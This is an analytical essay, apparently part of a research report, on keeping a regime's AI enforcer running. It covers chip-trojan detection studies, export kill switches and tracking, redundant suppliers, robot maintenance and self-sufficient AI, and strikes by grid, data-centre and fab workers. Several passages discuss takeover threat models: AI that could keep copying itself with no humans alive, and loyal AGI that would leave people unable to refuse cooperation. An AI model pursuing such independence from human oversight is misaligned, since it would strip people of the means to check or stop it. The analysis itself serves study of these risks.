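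*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 paper by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, tested how well microscope images reveal changes to chips. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the team could not alter finished chips, so one researcher secretly altered the design files instead. The others ground away the back of each chip and used an electron microscope to photograph the lowest layer, which holds the standard cells, small circuits that each do one simple operation. Software then compared the images with the altered design.

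| Process node | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

In total, the software found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, or about one per 6,600 cells. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. A person could check a few hundred suspicious cells by eye, so the three missed changes matter more. In each of them, the researcher had replaced one cell with another.

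Puschner and colleagues thought sharper images and better software would help. Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images and found all 40 changes, with fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. But they found that some cells look the same from the back even though they do opposite things, such as passing a signal on unchanged or inverting it. The 28-nanometre chip had five such pairs. The researchers designed but did not build two versions of a processor in which swapping two or three cells disabled its limits on what programs may do. They expect the problem to get worse with newer manufacturing processes.

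A designer can prevent these particular swaps by leaving certain cell types out of the design. When Dorschel and colleagues left nine out of the 28-nanometre design, its area, delay and power each rose by less than 0.05%. An attacker could still insert those cells, but they would no longer look like any cell that belonged there. The study doesn't cover changes to dopants, or trojans added before the design was finished.

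Other recent work looks for trojans without destroying the chip. TrojanLoC uses language models to find suspicious parts of a design while it is still code. *COVERT* (2026) is meant to trigger hidden trojans in off-the-shelf hardware by causing rare events inside it. Such methods are hard to compare, and *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (2026) examines how a test's set-up affects the results. Many detectors learn from a public collection of sample trojans, and a real attacker would presumably avoid anything in it.

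### Sabotage on record

Soviet agents who bought Western technology in the 1980s sometimes received doctored goods. In 1981 France passed on a KGB officer's documents about what the Soviet Union was trying to obtain. Gus Weiss, a White House official involved in the response, wrote in 1996 that altered chips had reached Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines had reached a gas pipeline. Thomas Reed, another former official, claimed in 2004 that sabotaged software had caused a huge pipeline explosion in Siberia in 1982. A former KGB officer from the region denied Reed's claim, and nobody has produced independent evidence for it.

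Documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe how the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers, installed surveillance devices in it and sent it on. After journalists published the documents in 2014, the equipment maker Cisco complained to President Obama. It later shipped some orders to unrelated addresses to hide the customers' identities from interceptors.

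Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant. The plant had no internet connection, so somebody had to carry the software in, probably on a USB drive or a contractor's computer. Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially confirmed this. The attack probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

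In September 2024 thousands of pagers belonging to members of the Lebanese group Hezbollah exploded, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The explosions killed about 40 people, including children, and injured about 3,000. Hezbollah had chosen pagers because it feared that Israel could track its phones. Israel had supplied the pagers through front companies, with explosives hidden in the batteries. Hezbollah had reportedly put some of the pagers through airport scanners without detecting the explosives.

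The best-known claim about tampered servers remains unproven. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2018 that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to circuit boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it, and British and American security agencies said they had no reason to doubt the denials. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published more in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

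Apart from the altered chips that Weiss describes, no confirmed operation is known to have changed the inside of a chip. The attackers chose easier targets, such as a shipping box, a battery or a contractor's computer. A regime that spent its whole budget on examining chips would leave those targets unprotected.

### Tracking and remote shut-off in exported chips

A chip's maker could also build in a way to disable it remotely. In 2025 China's internet regulator demanded that Nvidia explain an alleged backdoor "kill switch" in the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. Nvidia's security chief denied that one existed, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* adds that its GPUs should not have such features either. The regulator published no technical evidence at the time, but Chinese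 officials later discouraged companies from buying the chip. An opponent might therefore do some damage just by making a regime distrust working hardware.

American lawmakers want to track exported chips to stop smuggling. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require chipmakers to include technology that verifies a chip's location, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). A later version lets the government choose among methods, including inspections and location signals. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that it calls only for "periodic" inspections, which would give smugglers time to move chips if they knew the dates.

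Location signals work by timing a reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds can be at most this far away:

300,000 km/s × 0.010 s / 2 = 1,500 km

Nvidia's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Georgetown University researchers judge in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* that tracking is affordable and would produce useful leads, but has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

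Tracking a chip does not disable it. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft bill avoids suggesting mandatory kill switches. Foster wants to go further with a separate bill requiring advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate. In 2025 he told Reuters that unlicensed chips should not be able to boot up. Neither proposal was law in early December 2026, although the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had just backed several bills on chip sales to China for the annual defence package (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)).

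If a regime bought chips abroad that needed a licence to run, it would give the seller's government a way to stop the regime's AI enforcer. A regime that made all the chips could use licences against its opponents, since a smuggled GPU would be useless without one. But anyone who stole the key that signs the licences could then run whatever they liked. If the enforcer's own chips also needed licences, losing the key could shut the enforcer down.

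### Four defences and their weaknesses

Making chips in a trusted fab reduces the number of outsiders who could tamper with them. The Pentagon began paying IBM for this in 2004, but IBM's fabs later went to GlobalFoundries, which an Abu Dhabi state fund owned. A trusted fab also buys its machines and software from other companies, and its own staff can still tamper with the chips.

Split manufacturing divides the work so that no single fab sees the whole circuit. One fab makes the transistors and the lowest wires, and another adds the upper wires. An attacker at the first fab has to guess which parts matter. Researchers have shown that this is often easier than designers hoped, because layout software tends to put connected parts close together. Split manufacturing also requires the second fab to align its wires precisely with the first fab's wafers.

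Imaging destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. It is also slow. Puschner and colleagues took 36 hours to photograph about one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip. At that speed, a die the size of an H100's would take one microscope about three and a half years, and its finer features would need sharper pictures. If someone altered the mask, every chip would carry the change and one good set of images could reveal it. A few swapped chips are much harder to catch. If a fraction p of the chips is bad and inspectors examine n of them, the chance of missing every bad one is:

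P = (1 − p)ⁿ

If someone replaced 100 of the year's 100,000 accelerators during shipping, inspectors who examined 300 would have a 74% chance of finding nothing.

All these checks depend on tools that somebody built. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made this point in a 1984 lecture about compilers, the programs that turn human-readable code into machine instructions. He described a compiler that would add a secret way in whenever it compiled the login program. It would also add this behavior to any new version of itself that it compiled, so programmers could read all the source code and find nothing wrong. Likewise, an AI enforcer that inspected its replacement chips would be running on the previous generation of chips, and a trojan in the old chips could keep the inspection from finding one in the new chips.

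The programmer David Wheeler later developed a test for Thompson's trick. It uses a second, independent compiler to rebuild the suspect compiler from its source code and checks whether the results match exactly. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers to escape detection. Running an AI enforcer on chips from several suppliers and comparing the results follows the same principle.

### Outvoting a bad chip

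Suppose a regime buys each generation of chips from three suppliers, runs every decision on all three kinds and takes the majority result. If an opponent has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of corrupting any one supplier, and the three are independent, the chance of corrupting at least two is 2.8% by the formula for triple redundancy. But the regime takes this risk again with each generation. If it replaces its chips every ten years, the chance that an opponent gains a majority at least once in 250 years is 51%, compared with 93% if it relied on a single supplier. Even with a majority, the opponent would need the two corrupted kinds of chip to give the same wrong answer at the same time, since three different answers would alert the regime.

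Real chip suppliers are rarely independent of each other. Leading-edge chipmakers all use ASML's machines, and three companies sell most of the world's chip-design software. To have independent suppliers, a regime that ruled the world would have to maintain three separate chip industries, with staff who could not collude. This would be more realistic with mature fabs than leading-edge ones.

Different chips also round numbers differently, so even untampered chips can disagree slightly, and a trojan might go undetected if its changes were small enough to pass as rounding differences. The regime could avoid this by using whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same result on every correct chip. It could also recheck a sample of decisions on old, simple machines made before its opponents had a chance to interfere. In the earlier example of a country that judged one case per person per year,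 about 90 space computer boards could recheck 1% of the cases, if they ran at their theoretical peak.

Comparing results does little against other kinds of attack. A chip that leaks secrets still gives the right answer. If someone falsifies the sensor readings, as Stuxnet did to deceive the operators at Natanz, all three chips will produce the same wrong result. A camera or police robot may have room for only one chip, which leaves no other results to compare.

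Tampering is therefore more likely to blind or stop an AI enforcer than to give it new goals. An opponent would have to corrupt several suppliers in coordination to change its decisions unnoticed, but might be able to stop it by corrupting one part that all the machines share, such as the firmware in their power supplies. Spares from the same supplier would have the same fault, which could stay hidden until the opponent used it.

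## Could machines do the maintenance and make the chips themselves?

A regime that feared tampering by its suppliers and repairers could try to replace them with machines. If it succeeded completely, it would have self-sufficient AI, which could keep copying itself even with no humans alive. Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI depends on both what AI can do and what work robots are already doing. If AI could run a power station through robots but people still did the work, the AI would not yet be self-sufficient, because without those people it might lose power before it could build enough robots.

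Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee's median guess is fifty years, and in their debate Lee saw a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen.

### Robot hands and repair bills

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots are not very useful but disagree about why. Lee thinks the bodies aren't good enough. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, while dancing is easier for a robot than picking up something fragile. Cotra thinks the AI controlling the robot is the bigger obstacle, as it was for self-driving cars.

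Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, also thinks hardware is not the main obstacle. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with hooks that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. An AI as capable as those people should be able to do a lot with simple grippers. But it would also need the right skills. AI Impacts notes that most people have hands that could do any of the work in the chip supply chain, but would still have to learn how to do it.

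Lee's other objection is the cost of repairs. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Binder expects robots to get much cheaper, because they use parts similar to a car's. A small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree already sells for about $13,500. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks:

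30,000 / (30 × 24) ≈ 42 days

The robot therefore has to work about 1,000 hours to cover its price. One that broke beyond repair after a week would have earned only about $5,000.

If robots can repair each other, the labour each repair takes matters more than the price. Suppose a robot works for M hours between breakdowns, and each breakdown takes H hours of robot labour to fix, including the work of making new parts. The share of the robots' time left for other jobs is:

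1 − H/M

If the robots break down once per week of continuous work (M = 168) and each repair takes 40 hours, they have 76% of their time left for other work. If each repair took 168 hours, they would do nothing but repair one another. A regime could therefore tolerate quite unreliable robots if they were easy to fix. Lee accepts that an AI population needing only a thousand bodies could manage with robots that broke down every week.

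Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of how many robots an AI population needs. Cotra thinks factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, and that millions of robots could sustain a sizeable AI population. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a fully capable prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, the total built would pass a million in the seventh year, 100 million in the fourteenth and a billion in the seventeenth.

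Lee doubts that production will grow so smoothly. Six years before the debate, he wrote that delivery robots from the company Starship seemed about to spread everywhere. The robots worked well, and the company has grown a lot since, but they are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that maintenance costs and low profits held them back.

### How many people would AI still need?

Cotra and Lee guess that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. Lee expects the number to stay high, partly because there are scattered jobs that machines can't finish. He also thinks companies will prefer cheap, specialised robots that do 95 to 99% of a job, with a person nearby to bring parts and make repairs.

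Cotra thinks the risk of an AI takeover would change if the number of people an AI needed fell from tens of millions to thousands. An AI that needs tens of millions of people depends on most of an industrial society continuing to work. If it needs only a few thousand, it could get by with a small group who had joined it willingly or been coerced. A regime could also watch, pay and train a few thousand essential workers much more closely than tens of millions, however much bargaining power those workers kept.

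AI may take over the planning before it takes over the physical work. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three phases, in the first of which AI directs human workers. The workers wear cameras and microphones, and the AI watches and advises them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold, because workers might become twice as productive, firms might be three times as well run, and the number of manual workers might double as people left office jobs. They call their work a rough research note, and these factors are very uncertain.

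Lee thinks AI could run a whole society by directing people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way. A regime using such a system would need fewer experts long before it needed fewer workers. A novice with an earpiece might service a chip-making tool, if the AI had learned the tacit knowledge of the engineers who used to do it.

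### Fabs and data centres in 2026

Leading fabs already move most of their wafers automatically. TSMC's *Intelligent Operations* describes a handling system that connects several of the company's largest fabs. TSMC still employed 83,825 people and expected to employ more than 100,000 by the end of 2026, according to TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total*. Lee assumes that machines already do most of the routine work in a fab, and that people are there partly because the machines sometimes need fixing.

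Chipmakers are now trying to automate that maintenance. In September 2026, Wang's *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* reported that Samsung had set up a department for fab robots. The department is expected to start with preventive maintenance, which still depends heavily on engineers. SK Hynix plans to have an autonomous fab by 2030. The company says AI has already cut the time spent on tasks such as equipment maintenance and defect analysis by more than half (Asia Business Daily, *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030*, 2026). This saves engineers time, but a person still has to open the machine.

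The robots are at an earlier stage. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026) describes a video of Samsung's plans in which a humanoid takes parts from a mobile robot and inspects a faulty machine. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are reportedly still working out a common standard for charging fab robots (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*).

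GlobalFoundries will begin testing Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot Atlas in early 2027, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026). The chipmaker already uses Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, Spot. The Korean news site iNews24 reports that two Spots have patrolled the equipment floor beneath a Singapore fab since April 2026, walking about 900 kilometres, making more than 90,000 inspections and completing 99% of their missions. The robots read gauges and measure temperatures, which is much easier than replacing a pump. The 99% figure doesn't measure how often the robots themselves needed repair.

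Data centres need fewer people than fabs. Software can detect a failed server and move its work elsewhere, but a technician usually replaces the broken part. Robots could probably take over this job sooner than they could service a fab, because servers come in standard racks and their owners can redesign them for robots. Leaking coolant pipes and burnt-out electrical equipment would be harder for robots to repair.

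Engineers have long used the word "unmanned" loosely. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a Japanese factory, due to open in late 1980 with 100 supervisory staff, where robots would make other robots "virtually without human intervention".

### Closure and the last few per cent

Closure is the share of its own parts that a production system can make. NASA studied closure in 1980 by designing a factory that could copy itself on the Moon. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a 100-ton "seed" that would land with robots to pave the site and dig up lunar soil. A chemical plant would extract useful elements from the soil, and other machines would turn these into parts and assemble them under a roof of solar panels. The factory would make its own mass in new equipment each year.

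Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated that a factory could reach 90 to 96% closure. Earth would have to supply the rest, which the NASA team called "vitamin parts" because the factory would need only small amounts of them. They included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make.

The last few per cent are difficult because a machine that makes a missing part has parts of its own. Suppose a factory starts with N kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, m further kinds that the factory doesn't already have. If the same is true of the new kinds, the total is:

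N / (1 − m)

Suppose a factory has 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, m kinds not already on the list. The full list would reach 2,000 kinds if m were 0.5 and 10,000 if m were 0.9. If m were 1 or more, the list would never end. The list does end for the world's existing industry, because people and machines together make every machine in it. But Freitas and Gilbreath write that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

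Raw materials have a similar problem. The NASA team calculated that the factory could reach over 90% closure by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of equipment. Full closure would take 45 kilograms of soil for a simple design using 18 elements, and about 3,000 kilograms for a factory using the same 84 elements as American industry. A regime on Earth has much richer ores, but it would also find closure easier if its machines used fewer materials.

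These percentages are by weight, which is a misleading measure for an AI enforcer. A regime with a million accelerators needs 100,000 dies a year. A bare die the size of an H100's weighs about 1.5 grams, so a year's supply weighs about 150 kilograms. The regime could make 99.99% of its equipment by weight and still depend completely on whoever supplied the dies.

In 1980, the NASA designers allowed about seven tonnes for the seed's own chip-making equipment, but a single modern EUV machine weighs well over 100 tonnes. A later proposal for lunar industry would land as little as 12 tonnes of equipment over about 20 years, with people operating it remotely at first. The industry would work in stages towards making all its own parts. A regime could build up in the same way on Earth, using a stockpile of the parts it could not yet make.

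### How fast could machines rebuild an economy?

Once machines could make everything they needed, they might do it quickly. Binder estimates the speed from US government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. Combined with figures on each industry's equipment and buildings, the tables show how much of the economy's output goes into producing more equipment. Binder's model covers 398 sectors of the 2017 economy and replaces all human labour with robots and computing, but otherwise leaves technology unchanged.

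For an economy with only one industry, the calculation would come down to:

g = p − d

Here g is the growth rate, d is the fraction of the equipment that wears out each year, and p is how much new equipment the economy could make in a year for each unit it already has, if it consumed nothing. The full model solves this balance for every sector at once and finds the mix of industries that grows fastest.

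Binder concludes that physical output could double roughly every year. With construction delays and more expensive mining included, output would double in 14 months (a growth rate of 0.59 a year) if factories ran as hard as they could in a national emergency, and in 9 months (0.95 a year) if they never stopped. If the economy reinvested only half its output, doubling would take about 20 months.

In the model, equipment typically loses 10 to 20% of its value each year and buildings 2 to 4%, however heavily they are used. If wear instead rose in proportion to output, the growth rate would fall by about 2.5 percentage points under emergency running and 9 points under non-stop running. Doubling times would lengthen to about 15 and 10 months respectively, so wear makes little difference to the result.

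A regime that only wants to keep what it has needs zero growth, so p only has to equal d. If 10% of its equipment wore out each year and it could otherwise grow at 0.59, it would need only about a seventh of its productive capacity for replacements:

0.10 / (0.59 + 0.10) ≈ 0.14

The true share might be even lower, because official depreciation figures include value lost as machines become outdated, which wouldn't matter to a regime that kept the same technology.

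But the model assumes full automation, so it can't show that full automation is possible. Each of its 398 sectors also averages over many products, so a sector could look easy to expand even if it includes an irreplaceable machine.

Readers of the model disagreed online about whether chips were such a case. One thought that the need to double leading-edge chip production every year could become the main limit on growth, because the industry is complex and slow to expand. The model's author replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment an economy needs, and that building more capacity could make up for long delays. But the author had not studied the question in detail, and accepted that the model might miss a chip bottleneck because it groups chips into a larger sector. Another reader suggested that EUV lithography might be hard to expand quickly, but that older process nodes would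 not be.

This dispute is about speed, which matters less to a regime that only replaces worn-out chips. Its fab would need to process only a few thousand wafers a year, but its robots would still have to service every tool in the fab and make the spare parts.

Binder also considers the case where AI can't automate a few tasks. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the others could move to those tasks, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is a good answer to the objection that such tasks would prevent rapid growth. But it doesn't make the economy self-sufficient, because production would still stop if nobody did the remaining tasks.

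Binder expects the change to start slowly, with several years passing before total output first doubles, because today's economy makes few robots and machine tools. The world's number of robots most recently doubled over six years, according to Forethought. In Davidson and Hadshar's second phase, fully autonomous factories might double the number of robots in about a year. This estimate seems consistent with Binder's result but is not independent confirmation of it, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with helping to suggest one of their two methods.

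Davidson and Hadshar's third phase relies on nanotechnology, with tiny machines that might double in number in days or weeks. They base that estimate on how fast fruit flies and rats breed, so this phase is much more speculative. Cotra also thinks AI might become self-sufficient through small, partly biological machines instead of humanoid robots. If that happened, a regime might be able to bypass today's chip industry. Lee agrees that a clever enough AI would probably find a method like this, but thinks it could take decades.

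### Does error correction work for a whole economy?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman rely on error correction. Some writers on AI safety object that it works for bits but not for an automated economy that keeps changing.

When a bit flips, other copies of the data show what it should be. Virus scanners have a harder task because they must recognise harmful software that may be new. Specifying every harmful thing a neural network might learn is harder still. In an economy of mines, fabs and robots, there may be no agreed description of an error. An old backup may not show how the system should work now, because the AI systems keep learning and the robots keep replacing parts. Checks also take time, and a fault can spread before they finish.

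One of these critics gives the example of Boeing, where workers left out the bolts that held a panel in place on a 737 MAX. The panel blew off in flight in January 2024, which the company's own procedures and government oversight should have prevented.

Defenders of error correction reply that engineers already run very complicated systems with low failure rates. The engineers add backups and safety checks so that small errors cancel out instead of building up, and a more intelligent system should be better at designing such protection. The critics accept that controls usually work, but argue that over a long enough time something will go wrong in a way nobody thought to check for, and that a system which keeps learning will keep producing new ways to go wrong.

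The answer depends on whether errors are eventually found. If u errors a year get past the first checks and each stays hidden for T years on average, the number of hidden errors levels off at about uT. With 100 errors a year and five years to find each one, the economy would contain about 500 hidden errors at any time. Engineers can design systems to tolerate a steady number like that. But if even one error a year can't be found by any check, the number of hidden errors keeps growing.

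The critics also worry less about the machines breaking down than about how they might change. They expect that parts of the system that happen to help it persist and expand will tend to survive, until the whole system becomes dangerous to people. If a regime relied on such a system, the robots might keep making chips and repairing power stations long after the AI enforcer had stopped upholding the founding rules.

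Freezing every design would make this less likely, because old records would remain a valid standard for checking new machines. But the regime would have to change some designs when a mine ran out or a material became unavailable, and it could not use the old records to check whether the changes were safe.

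## Would the people who run fabs, grids and data centres keep leverage?

As long as a regime needs people to service its machines, those people can hurt it by refusing to work. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), the American political scientist Gene Sharp argued that rulers get all their power from subjects who obey orders, run the railways and supply specialist knowledge, and that they lose it if enough of those subjects stop.

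Some people's refusal matters far more than others'. In *Forces of Labor* (2003), the sociologist Beverly Silver traces workers' structural power to scarce skills and to jobs where a local stoppage spreads through a tightly connected system. The political theorist Timothy Mitchell applies a similar idea to energy in *Carbon Democracy* (2011). Coal reached cities along a few railways and through a few docks, so miners, railwaymen and dockers could cut off a whole economy. Oil needed fewer workers, who stayed above ground where managers could watch them, and tankers could avoid a blocked port.

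Sharp's theory has a known gap. The peace researcher Johan Galtung pointed out that rulers may not need the people they oppress, in which case those people's refusal to cooperate does the rulers little harm. In a Forethought report, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how AI could widen the gap. They divide coups and revolutions into those in which essential supporters, such as soldiers, rebelled or stood aside, and those that could succeed even if such supporters stayed loyal. If loyal AGI systems did all the critical work, no essential supporter could rebel, and the side with those systems would defeat everyone else if its advantage in strength were large enough.

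That argument holds only for jobs that have been automated. A regime might automate its police years before its power stations, and a loyal police force can't necessarily run a power station.

### Ulster and Iran

In May 1974 a Protestant group, the Ulster Workers' Council, called a general strike against Northern Ireland's new Executive, in which unionists and nationalists shared power. Many people went to work on the first morning. But four-hourly power cuts had begun at 7 am, and by lunchtime several large factories had closed for lack of electricity, according to The Irish News.

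The Executive lasted two weeks into the strike. Melaugh records in *Ulster Workers' Council Strike* that Executive members learned on day 4 that the Army could not run the power stations alone. By day 6 electricity output was about a third of normal. On day 13 soldiers took over 21 petrol stations, and the strikers announced that the Ballylumford power station would close at midnight. The Executive's leader resigned the next day.

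Not all the strikers were willing. Gangs blocked roads and intimidated people, and Melaugh lists power station technicians among the strike's early opponents. But the Ballylumford workers refused to join a second strike in 1977, and it collapsed after about ten days, which suggests that electricity mattered more than roadblocks.

Iran's oil workers needed months to help bring down the Shah. He had survived mass demonstrations since January 1978, and *Oil, labour and revolution in Iran* (Jafari, 2018) argues that the oil strikes that began in September were pivotal. Resources for the Future reports that production fell from 5.8 million barrels a day to 1.1 million in November. Time's *A grim week of strikes, slowdowns and lingering discontent* puts the lost revenue at about $60 million a day, which roughly fits The Harvard Crimson's (1978) figure of more than $1 billion for a 15-day strike.

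UPI's *Iran strikers seize building* (1978) reports that many strikers returned to work in November for a 22% pay rise and to avoid dismissal. In December a new slowdown cut output by a third, and late that month exports stopped, according to a news report on Past Daily. The Shah left the country on 16 January 1979. Weekly Worker's *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil* puts oil workers at only 2.3% of Iran's workforce, or 4.5% with subcontractors' employees.

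The Shah's fall had other causes besides the strikes. Demonstrations continued throughout, and in February the army's leaders declared themselves neutral, which ended the monarchy. A regime with robot soldiers would not have to fear its army declaring neutrality, but it would still have to fear what happened in Ulster, where loyal soldiers lacked the skill to replace the strikers.

### American air traffic controllers and Belarus

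The American government had substitutes ready when its air traffic controllers struck on 3 August 1981. According to NTSB's *Air Traffic Control System*, about 11,400 of the 17,272 controllers walked out. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, then dismissed those who had not. Airways reports that the strike grounded about 35% of daily flights at first. According to ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981*, traffic was back to 75% of normal within two days because officials had drawn up detailed plans long before.

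*More Than a Labor Dispute*, a history of the strike, reports that about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 non-strikers and 900 military controllers filled in. About a third of the usual number of controllers was therefore handling three-quarters of the traffic. They could not have kept that up indefinitely, but they only had to do so until new recruits qualified. The FAA began hiring on 17 August, according to UTA Libraries' *The 1981 PATCO Strike*.

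Strikers in Belarus gave way before their absence had done much damage. After the disputed presidential election of August 2020, workers at tractor and truck factories, a refinery and the country's potash mines stopped work or threatened to. President Lukashenko's police arrested strike leaders. Managers threatened dismissals, which were easy to carry out because most Belarusian employees had short fixed-term contracts. The electricity stayed on. When staff at state television walked out, Russian specialists replaced them, and Russia lent the government $1.5 billion. An attempt at a national strike in October drew too few people to have much effect.

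### Samsung's chip plants

Samsung's disputes show how much a company's position can change in two years. In July 2024 it had its first full-scale strike. According to The Asia Business Daily, the union counted 6,540 participants, but the chip lines reportedly ran smoothly. Daum's *Samsung Electronics employees to resume work after 25-day walkout* reports that the strikers went back without an agreement, and that their union wanted to ease the financial burden on its members. The union had asked for a 5.6% pay rise, and Samsung had offered 5.1%. The union settled for 5.1% in March 2025, according to IndustriALL's *NSEU concludes collective bargaining agreement with Samsung* (2025).

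By 2026 the AI boom had made memory chips scarce and Samsung's profits enormous. Samsung workers' main grievance was that the rival chipmaker SK Hynix paid much larger bonuses. On 23 April many of them skipped a night shift after a rally. The union said that production for outside customers fell by 58% and memory production by 18% during that shift (Jin, 2026, *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says*). Samsung declined to comment. The drop fits Lee's suggestion, in a debate with Cotra, that automated fabs still need people at night to fix machines.

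The union then threatened an 18-day strike. Fortune (2026) reports that Samsung thought this could shut its plants completely. The prime minister warned of up to 100 trillion won ($66 billion) in damage, according to Newsday (2026). Officials threatened to use emergency powers, and a court ordered the union to leave enough people at work to protect the equipment and materials.

Samsung settled about an hour before the deadline. Quartz (2026) reports that the deal puts 10.5% of the chip division's operating profit into a special bonus pool. A memory worker with a base salary of 80 million won could receive about 626 million won in bonuses for the year.

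### A race between shortage and replacement

These cases suggest a rule. Let B be the time before the stoppage costs the regime something it can't do without, R the time it needs to replace the workers, and E the time the workers can hold out. They have leverage only if:

B < R and B < E

In Ulster, the system could run for less than a day without the strikers, and the government had no one to replace them. The strike by American air traffic controllers also caused disruption on the first day, but replacements could handle most of the traffic after two days. In Belarus, the strikers couldn't hold out long enough.

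Britain's coal miners provide a cleaner test, because their work stayed much the same while coal stocks changed. Their 1972 strike caused power cuts within weeks and won them a large pay rise. Before the 1984–85 strike, the government built up large coal stocks at power stations, and during it some miners kept working. That strike lasted almost a year without causing power cuts, and the miners lost.

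Samsung's workers could hurt their employer within hours because it lost sales immediately. Someone who already owns the chips is in a different position. Take the regime with a million accelerators that replaces a tenth of them each year. An 18-day strike would deprive it of this many:

100,000 × 18 / 365 ≈ 4,900

That is 0.5% of its fleet. If the strike also ruined four months' worth of unfinished wafers, the loss would still be under 4%.

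### Who could stop an AI enforcer?

The rule's results vary widely along the supply chain. The times below are rough estimates that assume the regime has made no special preparations.

| Workers | Time before the AI enforcer suffers | Time to replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Grid and power station staff | Hours to days | Months or more |
| Data-centre technicians | Months | Weeks to months |
| Fab staff | Years | Years, perhaps decades |

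Grid staff have the most leverage, since data centres store little energy and power station operators take a long time to train. But a regime that expected trouble could train reserve crews or put its AI enforcer beside its own power station.

If technicians were absent, the damage would build more slowly. If 4% of GPUs fail each year, about 15% of eight-GPU servers would have lost at least one GPU after six months. If other parts cause twice as many failures as the GPUs do, and any failure stops a server, 39% of servers would have stopped by then. That is serious, but a regime could probably train people to swap parts before that point, especially if an AI guided them using a camera and an earpiece.

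Fab staff are the hardest to replace and the slowest to be missed. With random failures and a mean life of ten years, a fleet with 25% more chips than it needs lasts 2.2 years before it falls short:

10 × ln 1.25 ≈ 2.2 years

A fleet that starts with twice as many chips as it needs would have enough for 6.9 years. Retraining might well take longer than that, so fab staff could pass the first half of the test. They would probably fail the second half. Samsung's union called off its 2024 walkout after 25 days, even though it wasn't facing a police state.

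Fab staff could do damage quietly instead. A wafer goes through so many steps that slightly careless work at each one could spoil most of the output. But the regime in the earlier example needs only 3,600 wafers a year from a fab that can process 240,000, so the fab could lose most of its output and still supply enough chips.

Fab workers would matter sooner to a regime that was racing a foreign rival or had just lost its data centres in a war, because it would need many new chips quickly.

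### What a regime could do, and what it would cost

Stockpiling is the simplest defence. At $30,000 each, a year's replacements for a million accelerators would cost $3 billion. But nobody can store a year's electricity for a data centre, so stockpiles best protect the regime against fab workers, who would already take the longest to hurt it by stopping work.

Surveillance would help an AI find organisers. It would be less useful against deliberate bad work, because somebody has to tell sabotage from an accidental fault. An AI that understood the fab well enough to do that reliably could almost do without its engineers' knowledge, though it might still need them for physical work.

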